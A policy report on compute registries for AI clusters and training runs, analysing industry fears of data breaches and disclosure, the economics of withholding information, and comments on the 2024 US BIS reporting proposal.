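# Fear of data breaches and industry resistance to compute registries

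## What compute registries ask for, and when a firm gains by withholding

A compute registry is a government-held record of large computing clusters, AI chips or large training runs. The firms that own or use the hardware report where a cluster is, how powerful it is, who owns it and, in some versions, what the owner plans to train on it. Governments have proposed several such registries since 2023, and some have built something close to one. Many of the firms that would have to report object that hackers could steal the records, or a court could order an agency to release them, exposing trade secrets and security details. The objection is plausible, but a firm that merely dislikes paperwork or scrutiny can raise it too.

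### Clusters, training runs and why governments want to know about them

A computing cluster is a set of machines joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. AI clusters use specialised chips, often many thousands of them. A training run is the process in which an AI model learns from data on such a cluster, and engineers measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control arm of the Commerce Department, proposed thresholds for both clusters and training runs when it proposed quarterly reports in the Federal Register (2024). A cluster counted as large if its network ran faster than 300 gigabits per second and its theoretical peak exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second. A training run counted if it used more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second would need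 a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to do that many operations at full speed. Real clusters run well below their peak, so several weeks is more realistic.

Governments take an interest in this hardware because they can count it. A large cluster needs a building, a power line and chips that very few companies can make, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists several uses for the figures. A government could see which firms and countries are able to build the most capable systems, and forecast who will be able to in a few years. After an accident, it could work with the cloud provider to shut down the system responsible and find out who had deployed it. Reliable figures might also calm a race between states. The paper cites the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when wrong estimates of Soviet missiles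 created pressure in the United States to build more. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required owners of large clusters to report the existence, location and total computing power of each one. The European Union's database of data centres, by contrast, grew out of energy policy.

Some designs collect information at other points in the supply chain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have chipmakers report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes a register of models that would list, among other details, the computing power used to train each one.

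The owner of a cluster and its user are often different firms. In early 2024, most of the data centres outside China that could train large models belonged to a few cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rented out most of the capacity. A register that records only ownership therefore misses who uses the compute, and extending it to cover use would require cloud providers to record their customers' secrets. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a focus on frontier AI catches only a small number of firms, which eases much of the worry about burden. But when so few firms file, removing their names from a record does little to hide their identities.

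### What a leak of each field would give away

Saboteurs, thieves and foreign intelligence services could use a data centre's location to attack it or get inside, but a rival firm would gain little from it. The location of a large data centre is also hard to keep secret, because the building draws a lot of power and shows up on satellite images. Outsiders have more trouble telling which large data centres hold AI chips, since most contain general-purpose hardware. A leaked register would identify the ones that do hold AI chips.

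Competitors would care more about capacity. A rival that knows how many operations per second a laboratory will have next spring can estimate the size of its next model. A supplier of chips or electricity can work out how badly the laboratory needs the next delivery and set its price accordingly. Foreign governments could add up the figures to compare countries' capacity.

Disclosing ownership is mostly harmless, but there are exceptions. A developer that buys land through a company with an unrevealing name does so partly to keep the price down, and a cloud provider's list of large customers would be very useful to a competitor's sales staff.

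Information about planned training is worth the most to other AI laboratories, but for the shortest time. A competitor could time its own release against the plan or copy the strategy behind it. Details of method are even more sensitive because they could help a rival rediscover an advance faster. Training data is also sensitive, and *AI Model Registries* advises that demanding detailed information on datasets would probably bring major pushback from laboratories and delay or disrupt the register. Most of this information loses its value once the model is on the market, so governments would lose less than it may seem by setting dates to delete it.

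Under the US proposal of 2024, firms would report the physical and cyber protections for their training process and their model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A description of these protections is of some use to a competitor but much more useful to a thief, especially if the same file includes the site's address.

The fields also differ in how easily anyone can check them. An agency can compare a reported location with satellite images and a reported capacity with chip sales or electricity use. It has almost no independent way to check a training plan for next autumn, or how well a firm separates its internal networks. Rivals can use the same outside evidence to learn most of what is in a checkable field without a leak, so the fields firms most want to keep secret tend to be the ones that are hard to verify.

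A register of many firms' filings is worth more to an attacker than any single filing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which favours reporting, concedes that the pooled data would be "a uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage" and that required reporting could undermine its own aims. So the more completely a firm's competitors report, the more effort an attacker will spend on the register, and the higher the risk to everyone's data.

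### Breach, lawful disclosure and use by the government

Comments on proposed rules tend to run three fears together, though they call for different remedies.

A breach is the theft of stored records or unauthorized access to them. The culprit may be a foreign hacking group or an employee with a memory stick. The relevant factors here are how the agency collects and stores the data and how much it holds.

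An agency can disclose registry data lawfully, for example in response to a freedom-of-information request or a court order, or by transferring it to another agency with looser rules. Encryption does not prevent this. How well founded the fear is depends on how statutes are worded and how courts interpret them. In the United States, firms once generally had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm before an agency could withhold their commercial data. The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, at least for information that a firm customarily and actually keeps private and provides under an assurance of privacy. A US firm that cites freedom-of-information requests as its main worry therefore has a weaker case today than it had in 2018.

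The third fear is that the government will use the data as it intended. Regulators might write stricter rules based on what they learn. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that governments could refuse licences to exporters whose reports look suspicious. A related civil-liberties fear is that a corrupt or oppressive government will misuse the records. Security measures can't address these fears, because the government is authorised to read the data.

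Some risks don't fit neatly into one category. An official who spends two years reading the filings and then joins a competitor has stolen nothing and may have broken no law, but still gives the competitor much of the value of the information in them.

### The reporting decision

A simple model helps to show when a firm gains by leaving something out. Take one field on the form and call it *i*. The firm reports it when

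p·Lᵢ + kᵢ < qᵢ·F

p is the firm's own estimate of the chance that the answer leaks, Lᵢ is its loss if that happens, and kᵢ is the cost of preparing the answer. If the firm withholds the answer, qᵢ is the chance that the agency notices the omission and F is the penalty. A sensible firm would include bad publicity and a worse relationship with the agency in F, as well as the fine.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a leak would cost a firm $200 million, and the firm thinks there is a 2 percent chance of one if it reports. Preparing the answer costs $1 million. If the firm leaves the field blank, the agency has a 10 percent chance of noticing, and the penalty is $10 million. Reporting then has an expected cost of $5 million ($4 million from the risk of a leak and $1 million for preparation), compared with $1 million for omission, so the firm leaves the field blank. The table shows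 what happens when the agency improves its security, its checking, or both.

| | Agency notices 10% of omissions (omission costs $1m) | Agency notices 25% of omissions (omission costs $2.5m) |
|---|---|---|
| Leak chance 2% (reporting costs $5m) | Firm omits | Firm omits |
| Leak chance 0.5% (reporting costs $2m) | Firm omits | Firm reports |

Cutting the risk of a leak by three quarters does not by itself change the firm's decision. No security promise could be enough, because even with p at zero the firm would still pay $1 million to prepare the answer, exactly what it expects to pay for leaving it blank. Enforcement alone would have to raise the chance of detection above 50 percent. Security and enforcement together work at quite modest levels of each. An agency that tests a new security promise while its checking is still weak may see no response and wrongly conclude that firms never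 cared about security.

Under the model, firms should most often omit fields where L is high and q is low. In a compute registry, that means planned training and cyber protections far more than location. Research on cyber-attack disclosure offers decent evidence that q matters. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that US firms disclosed with attacks that firms hid and outsiders later discovered (*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Share prices fell by 0.72 percent in the month after a disclosed attack and by 3.56 percent in the month after a hidden one was discovered, so the hidden attacks were probably more serious. From this gap, they estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors put the chance of one at about 40 percent. Firms with fewer analysts watching them hid more. The study covers only hidden attacks that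 eventually came out, so the true extent of withholding is unknown.

Germany ran something like an experiment on the penalty for withholding. Since 1987 the law had required private limited companies to publish annual accounts, but local courts barely enforced it and most firms did not comply. A 2006 law introduced a central monitor and recurring fines of €2,500 to €25,000, and compliance among unlisted firms rose from about 16 percent to above 90 percent. *Is the risk of product market predation a cost of disclosure?* (Bernard, 2016) found that heavily indebted firms with little cash had been especially likely to withhold their accounts, and more so where rivals were well placed to start a price war against them. Those firms had a real secret to protect, which was that they would not survive such a war, but they disclosed it once they faced the fines. Central bank data on firms with bank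 loans show that the accounting quality of the former holdouts fell after the reform, and the monitor could detect a missing filing much more easily than a poor one.

That detail points to an option between answering fully and leaving a blank. In minimal reporting, a firm gives the least that the wording allows, such as a range, a total or a sentence of boilerplate, and faces no penalty. In the bottom right-hand cell of the table, full reporting costs the firm $2 million. If the form accepts a broad range whose leak would cost only $20 million, reporting the range costs $1.1 million, so the firm will give the range. The agency then still lacks the number it wanted, even though better security and stronger enforcement have both worked. How much the agency learns from a register depends heavily on how the drafters word each question.

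Large firms can also try to change the rule. They pay for a lobbying campaign once, but if it succeeds they save money on every field in every reporting period. When only a handful of firms must file, each gets a large share of the savings and is less tempted to let the others pay for the campaign. Open defiance is unattractive to these firms anyway, because the agency knows who they all are. Lobbying of this kind can work. *Comments that Count* (2026), a study of company letters on governance rules proposed by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found that public firms' letters are more likely to be cited in the final rule and to lead to material changes in the direction the firms wanted.

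Other firms will arrange to fall outside the rule. *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya, 2018) estimates that, among European private firms near the size at which they must publish an income statement, at least 8 percent keep themselves smaller to avoid it, giving up more than 6 percent of their assets on average. A cluster owner could in principle do the same by splitting a cluster or slowing the links between its halves, though this would reduce its performance.

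The model leaves out a good deal. Many firms file honestly because their lawyers tell them to, without calculating q. Losses do not simply add up across fields, as the pairing of an address with a description of the site's defences shows. A firm that fears how the government itself will use a truthful answer faces a further loss that does not depend on p. That loss also belongs on the left-hand side, and an outsider reading the firm's comments will find it very hard to separate from p·L.

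### The economics of keeping quiet

Accountants have studied this trade-off for four decades under the name "proprietary cost", meaning the harm a firm suffers when it discloses something that competitors or others can use against it. The classic model is Robert Verrecchia's from 1983, which Zhu (2015) lays out step by step in *Discretionary Disclosure*. In this model, a manager sees a signal of the firm's value and chooses whether to publish it. Traders then set the share price, which the manager wants to be as high as possible.

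If publishing costs nothing, silence unravels. Traders treat a silent firm as an average of all the silent firms, so the best of them gains by speaking up. That lowers the average, the next best speaks up, and the process continues to the bottom. Now add a proprietary cost c. Silence becomes ambiguous, because a quiet firm may have bad news or may have good news that is not quite good enough to be worth c. The outcome is a threshold, x̂, below which managers stay silent. Leaving aside an adjustment for risk, it solves

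E[u | y = x̂] − c = E[u | y ≤ x̂]

where u is the firm's value and y the manager's signal. The left side is the price if a manager exactly at the threshold publishes; the right side is the price if the same manager says nothing.

In a simplified version of the model, firms are equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $100 million, and each manager knows the firm's exact value. Firms worth less than the threshold x̂ stay silent, and their average value is x̂/2. A firm at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so x̂ − c = x̂/2, and the threshold is twice the proprietary cost c. If that cost is $10 million, every firm worth less than $20 million stays silent.

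A registry differs from Verrecchia's market in two ways, which have opposite effects on a firm's willingness to disclose. Traders automatically mark down the price of a firm that stays silent, but an agency reacts to a blank field only if somebody notices it, so a registry needs penalties to discourage withholding. However, a confidential filing reveals the secret to rivals only with probability p, whereas publication is certain to reveal it, so a firm might file a figure that it would never publish. *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting* compared confidential plant-level data at the US Census Bureau with the same firms' published accounts. It found that firms were more likely to fold a line of business into a larger unit in public when separate figures would have helped competitors or exposed poor management, even though the Census Bureau already had the detail. The Bureau's confidentiality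 rules may not deserve all the credit, but the comparison shows that firms can withhold information from the public and still report it to the state.

Later work mostly supports the idea that proprietary costs are real. Ellis, Fee and Thomas's *Proprietary Costs and the Disclosure of Information About Customers* (2012) found robust evidence for it in three decades of data on whether US firms identify their customers. Li, Lin and Zhang's *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (2018) came closer to a causal test by using the spread of the "inevitable disclosure doctrine" across US states. Under this doctrine, a court can stop an employee from joining a rival because the new job would inevitably draw on the old employer's secrets. Where courts adopted it, firms revealed less about who their customers were. Perhaps once rivals could no longer learn secrets by hiring a firm's employees,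 the firm had more to gain from limiting its own disclosures. If so, AI laboratories that tighten their internal security may become more reluctant to file with a registry, because their secrets would then be most likely to leak through it.

### Telling fear from pretext

A firm that tells an agency a proposed register would endanger its trade secrets may believe this. It may also object to the cost of compliance, expect its truthful answers to be used against it in a lawsuit, or not want officials looking closely at its business. A firm with any of these motives would write much the same letter, because trade secrecy is the most respectable argument available.

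*Do Companies Lobby Against Mandatory Disclosure to Protect Proprietary Information?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) summarises Ying Zhou's study of one such episode. In the 1990s the body that sets US accounting standards proposed that companies break down their results into finer business segments, and many firms protested that competitors would benefit. The final standard was milder than the proposal, so some of the protesters could go on reporting as before while others had to reveal more. Sales growth and profit margins fell at the firms that had to reveal more, relative to the others, and the decline came only after the rule, so the firms' concern about competitors seems to have been sincere. The journal version, *Proprietary Costs and Corporate Lobbying Against Changes in Mandatory Disclosure*, adds that the effect was stronger where firms had to add more segments.

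Zhou cites earlier research on stock options, in which companies warned that counting options as an expense would hurt performance, but the evidence suggested that executives wanted to keep their pay out of view. *Comments that Count* reports a similar pattern for governance rules. The firms that wrote letters tended to have weaker governance, their letters mostly favoured management, and when such letters succeeded, the firms' share prices fell. Governance rules threaten managers more directly than a form about hardware does, so the finding is a reason to be wary of comment letters in general, but it doesn't show that AI companies' objections are self-serving.

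Akamah's *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity* found that firms under the same disclosure rule can also have sincere or insincere reasons for secrecy. The SEC requires firms to name any customer that brings in at least 10 percent of sales, if losing it would do material harm. Firms have some discretion over what counts as "material", and in a sample from 1999 to 2013 they acknowledged major customers but withheld their names 42 percent of the time on average. Akamah split the sample by how profitable the customer relationships were. Firms with very profitable relationships hid more names when they faced many privately held rivals, which fits a fear of competition. Firms with very unprofitable ones did the same, although they had no enviable profits to guard. They apparently used competition as an excuse to hide a bad deal from investors.

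Another approach is to make secrecy harder to claim and see which firms still claim it. US chemical law has done this by accident. *Worse than we thought* (2010), by Richard Denison, a scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, describes the history, drawing on a 1992 report commissioned by the Environmental Protection Agency. Until 1982, the agency required firms to justify a confidentiality claim for a new chemical at the time they made the claim. About 70 percent of notices in those years claimed the chemical's identity as confidential. The agency then dropped the requirement, and by 1990 the share was 92 percent. Under a different law, which required proof up front and punished false claims, firms claimed trade secrecy on 23 forms out of more than 70,000. That law also allowed claims on fewer kinds of information, so bluffing does not explain the whole gap.

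The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2005 that the EPA challenged only about 14 confidentiality claims a year and that companies withdrew nearly all of them. But the EPA chose claims it already suspected, so these may not have been typical. When it later reviewed a larger batch of 667 claims, it approved 97.8 percent in whole or in part, according to EDF, which complained that the explanations were too vague for anyone to judge. Many claims were probably made out of habit and many were probably legitimate, but nobody can give a reliable ratio. According to the law firm Steptoe, claims under the chemicals law now lapse after ten years, starting in June 2026, unless the company reasserts and substantiates them. The claims that companies let lapse will show which secrets they still consider worth the paperwork.

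None of these methods carries over neatly to a compute registry. Zhou's needs the information to come out, and a registry that works never lets it out. The better observation would be to change one thing at a time and watch the filings, holding the questions and penalties constant:

| If the main motive is | Filings should improve when | They should barely move when |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of breach | The agency takes the data offline or stores less of it | A statute bars publication |
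| Fear of lawful disclosure | A statute bars publication | The agency buys better security |
| Fear of use by the government | The law restricts what officials may do with the data | Security and secrecy both improve |
| Cost of answering | The form gets shorter | Any protection improves |

If firms sincerely fear a breach, stronger protection should lead them to give fuller answers in a form's sensitive fields and change little in the others. The evidence would be better if some firms received the protection before others, because a general change in mood could not then explain the difference. Rule-makers almost never make such comparisons easy, because they tend to revise the questions, the penalties and the confidentiality clause at the same time.

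In the meantime, two signs of whether a firm's objection is sincere are easier to check. The first is whether the firm already tells investors, journalists or planning authorities what it wants to keep from the registry. A company that publicizes the size of its cluster has a weak claim that the size is secret, although it may still have good reason to withhold how it guards the building. The second is how the firm responds when the agency grants the protection it asked for. The objection was probably sincere if the firm then drops it, and probably not if the firm raises a new one.

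### What makes a security promise credible

A promise of confidentiality affects p only if the firm believes it. The firm has reason to believe it if the data holder has a good record, would suffer for breaking the promise, or would find it technically hard to break, and a general assurance such as "We take security seriously" meets none of these conditions.

Legal constraints are the familiar way to protect company data. A statute binds more tightly than an agency's policy, because the next administration can rewrite a policy on its own. A ban with a narrow list of exceptions also protects firms better than a broad ban with an escape clause. Personal liability helps too. Under US chemical law, EPA staff faced criminal penalties for wrongful disclosure, and Denison reports that the agency guarded company data about as closely as other parts of government guard top-secret material. The agency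 also became reluctant to release anything, including material the law meant the public to see. Nothing offset that reluctance, because firms faced no penalty for false confidentiality claims.

Because statutes do little to stop hackers, firms look at how the data arrives, where it is stored and how many people can open it. GAO found that when the EPA shared confidential chemical data with other federal agencies, it made sure that those agencies briefed their staff on security, kept the data off systems open to the internet and locked it away when nobody was using it. Chemical industry representatives told GAO that they would accept sharing with state governments too, on condition that the states used the data only for legitimate purposes and protected it from improper disclosure. This suggests that secrecy was not purely a pretext, since an industry using it that way would have done better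 not to offer any conditions.

Collecting less is the most dependable protection, because a breach cannot expose data the agency never collected. A range may serve the agency's purpose as well as an exact figure. A deletion date limits how much a single breach can expose, and the government loses little by deleting data that quickly goes out of date. The chemical companies told GAO that confidentiality could lapse after five years or more unless they renewed the claim, and training plans probably go out of date faster than chemical formulas.

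Limits on how the government may use the data address firms' fear of the government itself. These limits are the hardest protections to make believable, because the government promising them also writes the law. It would help to keep the data from offices that regulate the firms or buy from them, and to make officials with access wait before working for a competitor. Each of these measures makes the register less useful to the government, which wanted the data to act on it.

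Security promises can also get in the way of enforcement. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (2024) that chipmakers and cloud providers report alongside AI developers, so that an agency could compare their reports. He also asked for a confidential channel through which employees could report problems. Both would raise q. But the cross-checks would also put the same facts into several filings, giving thieves more opportunities to steal them.

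Technology may eventually ease that conflict. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes chips that keep cryptographically secured logs of their work. The developer would hold the logs and show them to an inspector on request, so the inspector could confirm how much computing went into a training run without taking away any records of it. A rough equivalent in nuclear arms control is the "information barrier", a device that confirms a warhead has the properties its owner declared without revealing anything else about it. Many of these mechanisms for chips were still at an early stage when the paper appeared in 2024.

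## The US proposal of 2024 for quarterly reports on AI models and clusters

The United States came closest to building a compute registry in September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that firms report their large clusters and training runs every quarter. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it, but proposed that firms send their notifications by email. AI laboratories, trade associations and campaign groups commented on the proposal. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The comments show what firms asked for, but how they would have filed is unknown.

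### From the executive order to the proposed rule

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, including individuals and universities.

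The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started with a single mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning frontier AI models. Its press release for the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), later described the survey as a pilot. The proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register on 11 September, with comments due a month later. It would have required quarterly reports from every firm above the thresholds for training runs (10²⁶ operations) or clusters (10²⁰ operations per second, networked at over 300 gigabits per second).

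The order had defined clusters slightly differently. Its definition, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), covered machines in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. BIS dropped the single-data-centre condition, so a firm could probably not have escaped the rule by splitting a cluster between two sites with a fast link. But BIS also raised the network speed threshold, which made the rule easier to avoid for firms that could tolerate slower links.

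The institute also suggested that a threshold of 10¹⁹ operations per second might be better. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would perform the 10²⁶ operations that make a model reportable in about 116 days, little more than a quarter. Under BIS's version, the developer would have had to report the training run, but a separate firm that owned the cluster would not have had to report the cluster.

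Firms would have reported in two stages. Every quarter, a firm would email BIS a notice of any qualifying activity planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the firm would have 30 days to answer them. If an answer was incomplete, BIS would request a new version within 14 days, and repeat the request until the answer was complete. The firm would have seven days to respond to any clarifying questions. A firm that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

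This procedure would have made it hard to leave a field blank, particularly since BIS expected so few filers that a small staff could have read every answer. It would have been less effective against minimal reporting, such as a training plan that omits important details.

BIS's questions had to cover four topics:

- current and planned training, including the physical and cyber protections around it
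- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws
- anything else relevant to the models' safety or to national security

BIS could also ask about other subjects. The list did not specifically mention a cluster's location or computing power, although the order required companies to report both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned about advanced AI escaping human control, asked BIS to add a topic covering the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters. The draft rule required BIS to ask about training plans and defences, where answers are hardest to check, but let it decide whether to ask about location and capacity, where they are easier to check.

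### What section 705 protects

BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct industry for national defence. The section, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, allows the President to demand reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

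A person who willfully fails to file a report required under the section faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If someone ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order them to comply and punish a refusal as contempt. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) warned that companies that failed to notify BIS might still have to produce the information and might also face prosecution. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The stronger deterrents would have been the threat of prison for an executive and a damaged relationship with the agency that decides on export licences. Because the offence has to be willful, prosecutors would have struggled to bring a case over a merely vague answer.

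The same section protects what firms report. Officials may not publish or disclose information that the President deems confidential or that the firm has asked to keep confidential, unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who willfully breaks this ban faces the same maximum penalties as a firm that willfully fails to report, though a $10,000 fine is a much heavier penalty for someone on a government salary. BIS also said its own regulations would make everything submitted under the rule confidential.

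This is a fairly credible commitment against lawful disclosure, since it rests on a statute and makes individual officials liable. It protects much less against a breach, because the section punishes deliberate disclosure but does not require anyone to encrypt the data, restrict access to it or delete it. An official whose mailbox is hacked has not willfully disclosed anything.

The exception is also broad. The Act's definition of "national defense" includes homeland security, energy production, space and help for critical infrastructure. Section 705 does not require the President to notify a firm or give it reasons before releasing its data.

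It is also unclear how far the ban limits sharing between agencies. Until 1992, the section contained a stricter paragraph on information collected by the Office of Price Stabilization, which controlled prices during the Korean War. Officials could not disclose that information to the public or to another federal agency, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress deleted the paragraph, and the surviving ban does not mention other agencies. The question matters because BIS carries out its industrial surveys at the request of bodies such as the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA.

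Section 705 also does not stop the government from using the answers to make policy, which was the purpose of collecting them. BIS wanted to know, among other things, whether it should stimulate the development of particular kinds of model and whether firms' models were secure enough for military suppliers to use.

Some critics doubted that BIS could use section 705 for this. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called on BIS to withdraw the rule as an abuse of emergency powers. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, notes that the government had mostly used the section for one-off studies of an industry, including a study of AI in 1994, and that a permanent reporting system was new. But he thought the section's wording was broad enough to support the rule. A lawsuit would probably have had to come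 from a leading laboratory, and in October 2024 none seemed inclined to sue.

### Sending secrets by email

BIS asked for comments on three subjects, including how to collect and store the data, but its own draft gave few details on this. Firms were to email their quarterly notices to ai_reporting@bis.doc.gov, and BIS did not mention encryption. It left the format of the detailed answers to later instructions, so it might have set up a secure website for those. But a thief could have learned from the notices alone which firms planned a very large training run or a new cluster in the next six months.

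BIS was more careful about comments on the rule. It told commenters to mark each confidential page and to scan a paper copy of the public version, because readers can sometimes recover text blacked out digitally.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which represents nearly 400 companies, gave the most specific criticism. It considered email unsuitable for sensitive information about AI models. Many offices encrypt an attachment and send the password in a second email, and SIIA pointed out that an intruder who can read the inbox gets both. It wanted BIS to keep the data in an isolated environment, control access to it and restrict what anyone could copy out. It suggested as a possible model the web portal where software suppliers certify their security practices to the US cybersecurity agency.

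METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, proposed keeping email but encrypting it end to end in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). BIS would publish an encryption key, firms would use it to scramble their messages, and only staff holding the matching private key could read them. METR also recommended strict access controls, secure hardware and software, and automated defences against phishing, messages that trick staff into giving away passwords. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform instead.

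All of these measures would have cost very little compared with what the rule was trying to protect, and they address a kind of theft that the Commerce Department had recently suffered. In July 2023, Microsoft disclosed that hackers based in China had broken into email accounts it hosted for about 25 organisations. One account belonged to Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge login credentials, so they didn't need anyone at the department to click on a bad link or choose a weak password. BIS could have lost its email in the same way even if it had followed all its own rules. Under METR's scheme, the hackers would have got only unreadable messages, provided that BIS kept the private key outside its email system.

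Firms therefore had a good recent reason to distrust a government inbox, but they said surprisingly little about it. SIIA referred to "recent breaches affecting government-held information" without naming one. METR, MIRI and the other two large trade associations did not mention the theft in their comments. Tact may explain some of this, since many of these associations' members need export licences from BIS. But a lobbyist trying to use the fear of hackers to defeat the rule would very likely have mentioned the hacking of the Secretary's own email.

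### What industry asked for

The laboratories that would have had to file reports were less critical than the early reaction to the order suggested. Bullock reports that a few of them commented and that none objected to mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic asked BIS to require reports every six months instead of every three, allow more time for answers, adjust some definitions and handle the information securely. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. Hugging Face (2024), which hosts openly available models, also filed comments.

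OpenAI's request concerns the government's use of reported information, while Anthropic's request for secure handling concerns a breach. OpenAI had some grounds for concern, because BIS's list of questions ended with a catch-all and BIS did not promise to ask only the listed questions.

The trade associations complained more. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer follow-up questions. It also wanted firms to be able to simply confirm that a previously reported cluster had not changed. It asked BIS to set out its security protocols in the rule, collect as little information as possible and offer a safer channel than email. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, wanted annual reports and devoted nearly all of its letter to the workload. It waited until near the end to ask BIS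 to keep the reports confidential, store them securely and exempt them from freedom-of-information requests.

All three associations raised the issue of freedom-of-information requests. US law already lets an agency refuse such a request when another statute specifically forbids release, and section 705 appears to be such a statute. The associations were probably asking BIS to confirm in writing a protection their members already had. Doing so would have taken BIS almost no effort and would have strengthened the firms' position in court.

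BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would need 5,000 hours a year in total. Dividing that total among 15 companies gives 333 hours each, the lowest average the estimate allows. If only five companies had to file, they would average 1,000 hours each. The Chamber mistakenly called 333 hours the maximum that BIS expected each firm to spend, and all three associations said the true figure would be much higher.

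If BIS's estimate was ten times too low, each firm would have needed 3,333 hours a year. That is less than the work of two full-time employees and would cost about $1 million at $300 an hour. The Center for AI Policy considered the compliance costs minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running clusters, and these figures support that view. The Chamber's stronger argument was that the reports would take time from the teams that manage computing infrastructure, build models, run red-team tests, forecast customers' demand for compute and give legal advice. Some of these people are hard to replace, and a seven-day deadline for clarifications could pull them away from other work at a bad moment.

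Less frequent reporting would also have reduced the damage from a breach, because BIS would have held fewer up-to-date plans at any one time. None of the three associations made this argument, although it would have linked their main request to protecting their members' secrets. They objected to the workload, and CCIA added that BIS itself would struggle to review so much information every quarter.

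Two of SIIA's other requests would have changed what BIS learned. It asked for strict data minimisation, so that firms would hand over only records closely related to national defence. Sharing less data would both protect firms from a breach and save them work, so it's unclear from the request which they cared about more. SIIA also wanted firms to be able to give "more open-ended, explanatory responses" to some questions. It argued, reasonably, that developers apply some safety measures to a finished application and others to the underlying model, and that a rigid form wouldn't capture the difference. But free text also makes minimal reporting easier, because officials can't readily compare two firms' answers or show that either is incomplete.

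The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* objected to the rule without mentioning data security. The think tank, which usually favours light regulation of technology, agreed that the government would benefit from knowing more about the AI industry. But it argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk and that BIS should use performance tests instead. It also thought the rule would burden open-source projects, where contributors work informally across borders and it is often unclear who owns the model. The omission of data security suggests that the concern was not simply a convenient argument for anyone who disliked the rule.

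### The groups that wanted more reports

Several nonprofits thought BIS was asking for too little. Some of what they wanted would have made firms' omissions easier to detect, but much of it would also have made a breach of the register more dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute proposed a registry of individual AI chips in large clusters. Within a year, chip sellers would have had to confirm each chip's location by timing a signal to the chip and back, which shows the farthest away it could be. The institute also wanted all the raw data from red-team tests, including odd results that companies might discard as flukes. This makes sense because an average can hide the one tester who came close to making a weapon. But the raw results would be worth stealing for the same reason, and the institute did not discuss how BIS should store them.

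MIRI addressed the problem more directly, accepting that the data was extremely sensitive but insisting that this was no reason "to allow insufficient reporting or oversight". It proposed three levels of confidentiality. The strictest would cover algorithmic secrets, the location of model weights and details of cyber defences, which BIS should guard like weapons designs. Results of tests for dangerous capabilities could go to selected agencies, and BIS could share low-risk information more widely. MIRI also warned that a leak would be a large security liability for the data centres.

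Sorting the data this way makes sense because a single standard of protection would be too weak for some fields or too cumbersome for others. But much of MIRI's list of desirable questions would have belonged in the top level. The list included chip inventories, electricity contracts, unpublished breakthroughs in training efficiency, recent security incidents and near misses, and details of employees who had recently left. A foreign intelligence service could use the employee details to find people to recruit. A firm nervous about sending BIS its training plans would have been far more nervous about sending all this, even with much better security.

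*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), instead asked BIS to share more information. It requested clear criteria for passing safety and security information to other bodies, tags for sending certain groups of reports to the right recipients, and perhaps a role for BIS as a clearing house. METR also asked BIS to explain how it might share information inside and outside the agency, but as part of protecting the data. Section 705 does not settle how far BIS may share with other agencies, so firms would have had to rely on BIS's guidance.

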